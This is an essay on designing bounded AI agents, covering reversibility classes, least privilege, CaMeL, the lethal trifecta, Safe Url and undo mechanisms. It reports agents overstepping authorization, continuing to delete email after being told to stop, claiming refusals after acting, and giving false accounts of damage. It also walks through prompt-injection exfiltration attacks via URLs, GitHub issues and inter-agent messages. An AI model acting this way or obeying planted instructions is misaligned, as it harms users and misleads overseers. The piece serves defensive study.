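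Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Such damages are a form of compensation, because they aim to put people where they would have been without the false statement. Still, the chatbot's promise doesn't fit R2 well, because nobody knew what it would cost to put right until the tribunal ruled, 15 months after the conversation.

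The tribunal's reasoning also applies to manipulation, although nobody had manipulated the chatbot in Moffatt's case. The tribunal required Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot to be reasonable. A customer who talks a chatbot into selling a car for a dollar would probably fail that test, but an innocent customer misled by a chatbot that someone else had manipulated could well pass it. The company would then have to compensate that customer.

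### Harmless steps that combine

All of these cases involve a single action with a visible effect, but an attacker can also leak data by combining calls that each change nothing. When an agent fetches a web page, it sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and an address can contain any text. An injected instruction can tell the agent to read a private file, add the contents to the end of an address on the attacker's site, and fetch that address. The server's log then contains the file, even if the server returns a blank page. Reading is R0 and fetching is normally R0, but together they have an R4 effect.

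A sequence can therefore have a higher class than any of its steps. A weakest-step score like Kang and colleagues' doesn't solve this problem, because their software checks only calls that change something.

Waghmare and Sufi deal with it by tracking the session. Once an agent has read data, their software treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on a list the operator has approved. This session guard can stop an attack without recognising it, but it is crude. It doesn't check whether the outgoing text is related to what the agent read, so it will also hold some innocent look-ups.

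### Noticing in time

If it takes time D to notice a harm and time A to act on it, and the chance to undo it lasts for time W, the harm is reversible only when D + A < W. A backup kept for 30 days can't restore a file whose loss is discovered on day 40. In the Air Canada case, W was less than a day, because Moffatt booked on the day of the promise. Almost three months passed before an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and that was only after Moffatt had sent in a screenshot.

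Operators can't rely on an agent to report its own actions accurately. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise when they should not act, describes post-hoc abstention, in which an agent carries out an irreversible action and then claims to have refused. Reports from a manipulated agent are even less reliable, since an attacker who controls an email assistant can have it make a payment and then delete the bank's confirmation. The suggested rule for R1, to act and then notify, is therefore safe only if the software that executes the agent's calls sends the notice, through a channel that the model can't alter.

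### The argument for extra caution

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives an economic argument for treating irreversible decisions differently. Its example, as Sunstein describes it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), is a choice between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to logging. Authorities who preserve the forest can still log it later, when they know more about what each use is worth, but if they log it now, they can't use that information to reverse the decision. An ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out the value of being able to choose later, so it favours logging too much.

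Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. Let B(0) and B(1) be the benefits, in the second period, of having preserved or developed the land. Nobody knows these values at first, but everyone will know them by the start of the second period. Authorities who preserve the land in the first period can wait and take whichever benefit turns out larger. If they had to settle the second period's use in advance, they could only choose the one with the higher average. The difference is the option value:

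E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The option value is never negative, because choosing after the facts are known can't be worse on average than choosing before.

The same calculation applies to an agent. Suppose outsiders ask a company's agent for a confidential price list. Sending it is worth $100 if the request is genuine and costs $1,000 if it is fraudulent, and 5% of requests are fraudulent. If the agent sends the list to everyone who asks, the company gains an average of 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $1,000 = $45 per request, which looks acceptable. If someone reliably checks each request first, the average is 0.95 × $100 = $95. The option to wait is therefore worth $50 per request, and a check is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the company could fully recall the list, waiting would add nothing, because the agent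 could send it at once and someone could undo the 5% of mistakes later.

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. Holding an email for an hour achieves nothing if nobody looks at it during that hour.

AI safety researchers have tried to build similar caution into agents themselves. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty for side effects from the numerical reward an agent acts to earn. The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent can still get back to some reference state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so once an agent has broken one of 100 vases, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the rest. If the reference is the agent's starting state, the penalty also gives the agent a reason to stop other people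 from making irreversible changes. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this penalty took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

Relative reachability avoids both problems by counting the options that the agent has closed off:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s in S, the set of all possible states. R(x; y) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. The current state is sₜ, and s′ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in its last step. The penalty d is the average loss of access to possible states. It is larger for breaking many vases than for breaking one, and changes that would have happened anyway add nothing to it.

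However, the size of the penalty is still odd. Suppose a room contains vases, each either whole or broken, and R records only whether the agent can reach a state. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking ten gives 0.999, so breaking the next 90 adds less than 0.001. Every state also counts equally, so the penalty is the same whether a broken vase was valuable or cheap. Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in small grid worlds and don't present it as a complete solution.

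Caution can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein makes this point about climate policy, where the money a country spends on cutting emissions is gone for good, just as the emissions would be permanent. An agent that has to wait for permission before it sends a message may miss a deadline that nobody can extend. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists agents that respond to fire emergencies among the riskier uses, and a rule against sending any message without permission could be dangerous for them.

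### The severity objection

A more basic objection to sorting actions by reversibility is that the size of a harm matters more. Sunstein points out that a lost wisdom tooth never grows back, but nobody takes special precautions to protect them. Similarly, American courts require a harm to be serious as well as irreparable before they grant a preliminary injunction, an order to stop an activity until the case is decided. On this view, irreversibility makes a large harm worse but is no reason for concern by itself.

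The reverse case, a compensable action that causes serious harm, is more worrying for an operator. Suppose an attacker gets a shop's agent to order $4 million of stock on terms that allow cancellation for a 20% fee. The order is compensable, since the shop knows the remedy and what it costs. But if the shop has $300,000 in the bank, the $800,000 fee will bankrupt it. The same agent might send a thank-you note to the wrong supplier, which is irreversible but costs nothing. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that compensable actions can cause serious harm, and they don't offer their classes as a substitute for judging severity.

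One can put both considerations, and the problem of noticing in time, into a single expression. If a deceived agent takes an action, the expected loss is

qC + (1 − q)L

where q is the chance that someone notices in time to undo it, C is the cost of undoing it, and L is the loss if nobody does. For an irreversible action q is zero, so the loss is L, which may be two dollars or the whole business. For a compensable action q may be close to one, but the operator still has to be able to afford C. If C is $20 and L is $5,000, raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the expected loss from $518 to about $70. Making the undo free would save less than $20.

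The objection defeats any rule based on reversibility alone, including one that lets an agent take every compensable action without a limit on the total. It doesn't make reversibility redundant, because severity is often much harder to estimate in advance than reversibility. A designer can read a hotel's terms and learn what a cancellation costs, but can't know what everyone who might read a leaked email would do with it. A designer who underestimates a reversible harm still has time to correct the mistake. The third premise of the argument for bounded design therefore needs a stricter reading, in which a harm counts as reversible only if the operator can afford to reverse it.

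### How well the classes work in practice

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. They drafted the labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, including every R1 and R2 tool, and rated 148 of them.

| Registry label | Tools | Share of registry | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
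|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 536 | 100% | 148 | 75 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are R4 and only 15% are R1, so an agent connected to off-the-shelf tools will not have mostly reversible actions by default. However, each label deliberately reflects the broadest effect a tool can have, and narrower uses may belong in a lower class.

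Agents also use irreversible tools much less often than these shares might suggest. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This supports the premise that useful work remains inside the bounds, although nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents read and edit files repeatedly. A small share of calls can also affect a large share of tasks. If irreversible calls were scattered evenly, a task of 50 calls would have about a one in three chance of including at least one. Anthropic also judged each call by itself, so if an agent read a file and then leaked it through a web address, that could have counted as two harmless calls.

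The ratings matched the registry for 75 of 148 tools, or 51%. That figure understates the agreement because the sample overrepresented the rare middle classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry gives about 74%. But the most serious disagreements are in R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking. Sufi confirmed one of its 31 labels and rated the other 30 higher. Experiments in the same paper support the higher ratings, since some standard undo commands for files and databases did not restore everything.

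Sufi co-wrote the scheme and approved 139 of the 148 ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so Sufi isn't an independent judge. At least one proposal was wrong because the AI put a browser search tool in R0 and overlooked an option that writes the results to a file. The ratings therefore aren't evidence of which labels are correct. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The three conditions depend on these assumptions, so two careful people can apply the same definition and disagree because they have different workplaces in mind.

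MCP servers already supply hints about their tools, such as whether a tool is read-only or destructive, but these hints are not a reliable guide to reversibility. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, 118 tools got a different class from the one in the registry. The hints can't express compensation, and they marked ten tools as read-only that the registry labels R4.

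To see how the classes would work against attacks, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model by late 2026. The runs came from the benchmarks AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection in simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The software checked whether a given policy would have paused each recorded call for approval. They did not rerun the agents or have anyone answer the approval requests.

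Attackers reached their goal in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The five classes with the session guard would have paused that action in all 29. A simple rule that pauses every write call and allows every read would have paused it in 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the classes with the guard would have required approval 1,904 times and the read/write rule 1,895 times. Pausing 11 more attacks seems worth nine more approval requests.

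All 11, however, depend on the assumption that fetching a web page can expose data. They come from a simulated workplace chat, where the guard treated web visits as possible leaks once the agent had read something. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the number of attacks paused fell back to 18, with 1,891 requests for approval. On these recordings, the five classes alone caught no more attacks than distinguishing reading from writing did, and the improvement came entirely from watching for combined steps. The assumption is sound, since web addresses can carry stolen data, but the size of the gain depends on how often an attacker uses that route.

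The replay also gives a rough idea of the burden on users. Agents had completed their task in 770 of the runs without an attack. With the session guard, 651 of these would have paused for somebody to answer at least one request.

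## Least privilege: limiting what the agent can reach

The surest way to stop an agent from taking irreversible actions is to withhold the access and tools it would need to take them. An assistant that can't open the payroll file can't leak it, and an assistant without a payment tool can't make payments that someone has to approve, cap or undo.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the principle of least privilege its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a survey of how to build secure computers. The principle is that every program and user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. They expected this to limit the damage from accidents and errors as well as from attacks. They also called for complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object. Agents need both, because a short list of permitted tools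 does little good if the agent can also open a command line and use it to do what the list was meant to prevent.

### Access inherited from the user

Agents often start with much more access than a task requires. The easiest way to connect an assistant to someone's inbox, calendar and bank is to let it act as that person. The assistant then has all of the person's access, even for a task like paying a plumber, which takes one email and one payment. Employers accept broad access for staff because employees can notice an odd request, ask a colleague about it, and expect to lose their jobs if they abuse their access. An agent using the same account doesn't come with these safeguards.

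OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends giving each agent its own identity and limiting its access to what the task requires. When an employee requests a task, the company's software creates a token that records who asked and what the task covers. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. If the task goes beyond its original scope, someone has to grant more access. The guide also advises companies to keep credentials out of the text that the model reads. The token that the PocketOS agent found lacked these protections. It was in a file the agent could open, and it could be used to erase the live database.

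Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily end its access. OpenAI warns that a credential may keep working elsewhere until it expires or someone revokes it, so an operator has to be able to both stop the agent and revoke its credentials.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

Many people restrict an agent by telling it what not to do. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried this in February 2026, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). She connected an open-source agent, OpenClaw, to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software apparently dropped the instruction to wait when it condensed the conversation to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting email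 and continued after she told it to stop. Yue couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. Her question restated the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence of whether the instruction was still in the model's input when the deletions began. The agent needed only read access to suggest deletions. If Yue had given it read-only access, the mail service would have refused every deletion, whether or not the model still had the instruction.

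In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep when only an instruction restrains them. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instructions, turned each into a runnable task, and varied these to make 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and software. Each task specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completion, and one or more actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the unauthorised action is posting on the forum from the user's account.

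The test environment deliberately left the unauthorised actions possible, but agents never needed them to finish the job. A simulated user answered questions but volunteered no information. Zhang and colleagues ran four models on every task, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. A fifth model judged the records and agreed with a human reviewer about unauthorised actions in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

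Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. Rates for the 24 combinations of model, effort and program ranged from 10.5%, for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for a version of GLM 5.3. These rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the tasks came from situations that had already led agents astray. But the judge checked only for the listed actions, so it would have missed other kinds of overstepping.

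The results give little reason to expect more capable models to make outside limits unnecessary. The rate of overstepping was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort, and combinations that completed more tasks did not overstep less. Agents also showed little extra restraint when more was at stake. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action did direct harm and in 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6% in another set of matched pairs), so an operator who thinks only about attackers may overlook a larger problem.

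### Privileges that fall as the agent reads

An attacker gains little by manipulating an agent that can do only what the attacker could already do. David C quotes a rule that achieves this, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that has read a stranger's email should therefore have no more access to the company's tools than the stranger has.

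If U is the set of actions the user may take, and W₁ to Wₙ are the sets of actions open to the people whose text the agent has read, then a strict version of the rule leaves the agent with

U ∩ W₁ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ

which contains only the actions that all of them may take. This set can shrink as the agent reads, but it never grows until the agent starts again with an empty conversation. After reading a colleague's message, the agent might still be able to book a meeting room. After also reading a stranger's, it could do almost nothing.

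The rule suits a customer-service agent, because customers should see only their own orders. It works badly when the user wants the agent to act on an outsider's message. For example, a plumber has no right to move money out of the user's account, so an agent that has read the plumber's invoice can't pay it.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a less restrictive principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The agent could still pay the plumber, as long as the decision to pay came from the user's request and not from the email.

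### Breaking up dangerous combinations

A designer can also let the agent read strangers' text but remove something else that an attack requires. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three features that together allow an attacker to steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate with the outside world.

GitHub's official server for connecting agents to its code-hosting site supplied all three by itself. An attacker could post instructions in a public issue (a discussion thread). An agent that read the issue could open the user's private code and send it out through a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. Willison gives more than a dozen other cases, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way data could get out. But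 a user who combines one company's email tool with another company's web tool can recreate the combination, and neither company can fix it.

The trifecta covers data theft but not sabotage. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens it to include access to sensitive systems and the power to change things. The rule allows an agent to do at most two of the following in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, the agent must be supervised, such as by requiring a person's approval.

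Meta applies this to an email assistant. Its designer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without private data, or require a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient before the assistant sends it. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might search the open web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

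An agent with only two of the three properties can still cause harm. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and fills in forms may have no secrets to leak, but an attacker could use it to send abuse to other people. An agent that can't send anything can still give its own user false advice. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't deal with spam, misinformation in the agent's answers or the agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS agent could still have erased the database even if it had read only the company's own files, which the rule permits.

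### Sandboxes and network lists

For agents that write and run code, designers usually enforce such limits with a sandbox, where the operating system or a similar layer restricts which files a program can open, which other programs it can start and which network addresses it can contact. Removing an agent's email tool achieves little if the agent can write a program that sends email. OpenAI similarly warns that a command line with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

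In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private project. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request. An attacker has hidden text in the project instructing the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. Even if the agent complies, the project's rules block both changes, and the agent isn't allowed to merge its work into the live product. The attacker can still waste the agent's time or get it to propose bad code, but someone can reject that code.

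Sandboxes often include an allow-list, which names the only network destinations that programs inside may contact. This would stop an agent from sending a file straight to an attacker's server, but destinations are hard to judge by name. Many legitimate websites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts at an approved site can end at the attacker's. Strangers may also be able to read what the agent posts on an approved site. In the GitHub case, the stolen code went out through GitHub itself, so an allow-list that included GitHub wouldn't have helped.

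### Rules for a single task

A sandbox usually stays the same from one task to the next, so it has to permit whatever the most demanding task requires. Progent, a research system from 2025, sets narrower limits for each request. According to *CapLite* (2026), which compares it with other defences, Progent generates a policy from the user's request, checks each tool call against the policy before the call runs, and updates the policy after each successful call. Certain reading tools are always available.

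For the plumber's invoice, such a policy could permit one payment and no other changes. It couldn't specify the account at the start, because the account number is in the email. If the designer leaves the account unspecified, the attacker can supply one. If a model that has read the email adds the account number later, the attacker's text can influence the policy. The restriction is still worthwhile, because it prevents the fraudulent email from getting the agent to delete messages or send files.

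### Separating the planner from the data

To pay the plumber safely, an agent has to use the email's contents without letting them determine which actions it takes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that do this to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
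| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its series of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside text and stores its answers where the planner can't see them | Change a stored answer, such as an address |
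| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | Change values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Affect the look-up, but not the wording of the reply |

Each design makes the agent less flexible. For a software agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having an isolated model convert untrusted documentation into a list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The agent then loses all the explanations and examples a programmer would want. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, wonders whether even this is strict enough, since an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which refers to a command that deletes files and fits within the limit at 29 characters.

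### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is a working version of the code-writing design. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and a capability here is a label on a piece of data that records where it came from and who may read it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles this in four steps:

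1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches the last email, has a second model extract Bob's address from it, and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it with a label that marks it as untrusted. The planning model never sees the text.
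3. The second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a value in the form of an email address. The interpreter labels this value as derived from the email, and therefore also untrusted.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks the policy for the sending tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

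Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the user's password resets to a stranger. The second model may be fooled, but it has no tool for forwarding anything, and the program has no line that does so. A more careful attacker might write that Bob has a new address and give their own. The second model would then return that address, and the program would try to use it. Willison's earlier dual LLM design would have sent the message. CaMeL can trace the address to an untrusted email, so it stops and asks the user for approval. This check matters more when the message contains a confidential document than when it contains a reminder.

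In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch.

Protection against false values, such as the attacker's address, depends on the policies. Somebody has to write and maintain these, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can do it well. Strict policies also make the system ask users more questions, and tired users may approve everything or create overly broad rules. CaMeL checks its policies at each call, so it may stop a task after earlier steps have taken effect. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor, also verifies the plan before it runs.

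The labels can also miss leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if a step that depends on the secret actually changes it. For example, a program might change a public variable only when a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance isn't low. The planning model writes the program, so an attacker could exploit this only if the program happened to have this structure. A second leak comes from the ordinary software around the interpreter, which retries failed attempts. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker could learn the whole secret one bit at a time over many retries.

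### What the restriction costs

CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before it sees any data, so it can't adapt if a spreadsheet is oddly arranged. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of every tool's output before the planner could write usable programs. CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates to four others. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

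Those runs had no security policies switched on, so they measure only the performance lost by keeping the planner away from the data. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. *ToolFence* (2026) describes CaMeL as significantly slower than lighter defences, because the programs it writes are typically longer than ordinary tool calls.

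Newer designs have reduced some of these drawbacks. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which every value keeps its label through every step, and used a proof checker to verify that the labels work as intended. With its policies always on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

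CaMeL's security benefit is hard to see on standard tests of the best models. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model. Without CaMeL, attackers succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, an older model, but only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But these attacks were fixed in advance, and a stronger attacker can quickly raise such low rates, as Gray Swan's already has, whereas CaMeL's control-flow guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack is.

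Strict access limits can prevent an agent from completing some tasks, so an operator probably shouldn't use them for every kind of work. An agent that sorts public news articles has little to protect, but the lost work may be justified for one that handles bank transfers. OpenAI also warns in its guide that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards tools with fewer safeguards, in which case a very strict design could leave a company less secure.

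### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and can fail in a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinator was asked to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. It obtained the applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

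The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator included the summary in its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated everything in that instruction as a trusted request, so its planning model read the attacker's text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

The remedy is to give each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. In this version, called multi-CaMeL, the interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering an instruction, and the labels stay attached to the data as it moves between agents. In the team version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents had passed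 from one agent to another as instructions. On AssetOpsBench, the extra protection reduced the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

### Disclosure and Safe Url

Least privilege has to be the main protection against disclosure, because disclosure cannot be undone. It prevents disclosure by limiting either what the agent can read or where it can send information. Requiring approval for outgoing messages gives only partial protection, since the agent has already read the information and may have another permitted way to send it.

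*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system of the same name that limits what the model reads. When the agent opens an invoice, a separate program stores the document and gives the model a reference number and a short summary, such as the vendor, the amount and the due date. The summary replaces email addresses, account numbers and web links with codes. The model can plan with the reference number, but only a trusted program can exchange it for the invoice, and only after a policy check approves the exact action.

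Ma and Schmid tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, on 496 attacked cases from a benchmark for leaks. Protected information leaked in 93.95% of cases with no defence and in 3.23% with SecureClaw. Another defence, Faramesh, stopped every attack in a separate test of harmful actions, but its leak rate was also 93.95%, so blocking harmful actions doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. The benchmark counts information that leaks into messages between agents or into shared memory, so not every leak would have reached an outsider. SecureClaw completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 68 for the undefended agent.

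OpenAI's Safe Url, which runs in products people use every day, limits where information can go. It guards against attacks that leak private text by putting it in a web address. The agent may request that address in the background, for example to load an image, so the user may not notice.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company didn't rely on a list of trusted sites. Besides the problem of redirects, a strict list would produce frequent warnings, and people would learn to click through them. Safe Url instead checks whether OpenAI's crawler has already recorded the exact address. The crawler records public web pages, as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it has recorded the address, the agent may load it automatically, because an address that was public independently of any conversation is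 unlikely to contain private information from the current one.

If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may share information from the conversation. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to navigation and bookmarks in its Atlas browser and to searches and navigation in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks. Small programs that the agent creates in ChatGPT run in a sandbox, which detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

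This is a good example of bounded design because the check works without recognising the attack and mostly doesn't interrupt ordinary browsing. However, it only covers data leaks through URLs. Safe Url doesn't ensure that a page is truthful or free of malicious instructions, and an agent that can also send email needs a separate control on email. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the mechanism a significant improvement but notes that small amounts of information can still leak.

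### Misusing what the task needs

Even perfectly chosen privileges must include whatever the task requires, and an attacker can misuse those. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, John Doe. The plan reads the calendar and emails the result to John's address. A stranger who can add a calendar entry can rewrite the body of the email, but can't change the recipient or add another step. John then receives the stranger's text from a colleague's account, which could help the stranger trick him.

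An attacker can also exploit a condition in the user's plan. Suppose the user says, "If the supplier accepts our terms, pay the deposit." A forged acceptance will trigger the payment, even though the agent has followed the plan and control-flow integrity holds.

Sometimes the right limit is hard to express in terms of tools. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The agent's permissions may cover both the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for new commitments. This works if the payment system can distinguish a renewal from an ordinary bill, which may be difficult when both arrive as invoices from the same vendor.

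Paying the plumber raises the same difficulty. A list of approved accounts can stop a payment to a thief's account, but the amount has to come from the invoice. A policy that refused every amount from an untrusted email would refuse every bill. A dishonest plumber whose account is on the list can therefore charge $9,000 for a $900 job, and the agent may pay it without exceeding its privileges.

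## Undo: snapshots, staging and compensation

Even after a designer limits an agent's access, the actions it can still take are much safer if someone can undo them. For example, if an agent overpays a dishonest plumber without exceeding its privileges, the account's owner needs a way to get the money back.

Designers have three main ways to make an action recoverable. A snapshot saves the prior state before the agent changes it. Staging holds a change as a draft until someone releases it. Compensation pairs an action with a later one that makes up for it, such as a refund for a payment. Only staging helps with disclosure, because an email discloses nothing while it is still a draft.

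*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for agents, used snapshots, staging and compensation. It proposed that people judge an agent's actions by their results instead of approving code in advance, because results are usually easier to judge. This is safe only if a bad result is reversible or small, so the software lets users undo actions where possible and otherwise limits what the agent can reach.

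For a database, GoEX can keep a change open until the user commits it. Until then the user is guaranteed to be able to cancel it, but other users may have to wait. Alternatively, the model writes a second command to reverse the first. GoEX tests this command on a small mock database, but the model also writes the mock database, so a faulty reversal could pass the test if the model is mistaken or manipulated. For web services, GoEX records which reversals have worked, on the principle that "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once." One error may be tolerable for a chat message, but not for the only copy of a file. Developers who need more assurance can supply the pairs of actions and reversals themselves.

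### Backups outside the agent's reach

A snapshot protects against a deceived agent only if the agent can't delete it. When the PocketOS agent erased the company's storage volume, any backup on that volume would have disappeared too, and a backup elsewhere in the cloud account would have been safe only if the agent's token couldn't delete it. A company needs a copy that can be deleted only with a separate credential, and that credential must be stored where the agent can't find it.

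*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 207 of them, an agent had done harm or someone had demonstrated an attack. Among those that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% described permanent loss, 29% recovery that took substantial effort, and 31% easy recovery. People are more likely to post about a disaster than a near miss, so these rates aren't typical. Relying on the agent to report the damage is also unsafe. Where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%.

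Git, the tool programmers often rely on to keep past versions of a project's files, is a weak defence against an agent. It covers only selected files inside one project, whereas 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project. It keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent with access to the project can delete or overwrite.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design that avoids this weakness. The language model runs in a process with no access to files, and a separate program carries out its tool calls. Before that program overwrites or deletes a file, it saves a complete copy that the model can't alter. A user can restore the copy with a command. By default, the program keeps up to 100 snapshots for up to 30 days.

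The limit of 100 snapshots could be a weakness. If the program discards its oldest snapshot to make room, an attacker could get the agent to damage an important file and then overwrite 100 trivial ones, which would delete the important file's snapshot. Giving each file its own snapshot allowance, or keeping every snapshot for a minimum period, would make this harder. In Fokou's main test the software blocked 277 of 280 attacks, but that result is evidence about the checks that run before an action, not about the snapshots.

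### When undo destroys later work

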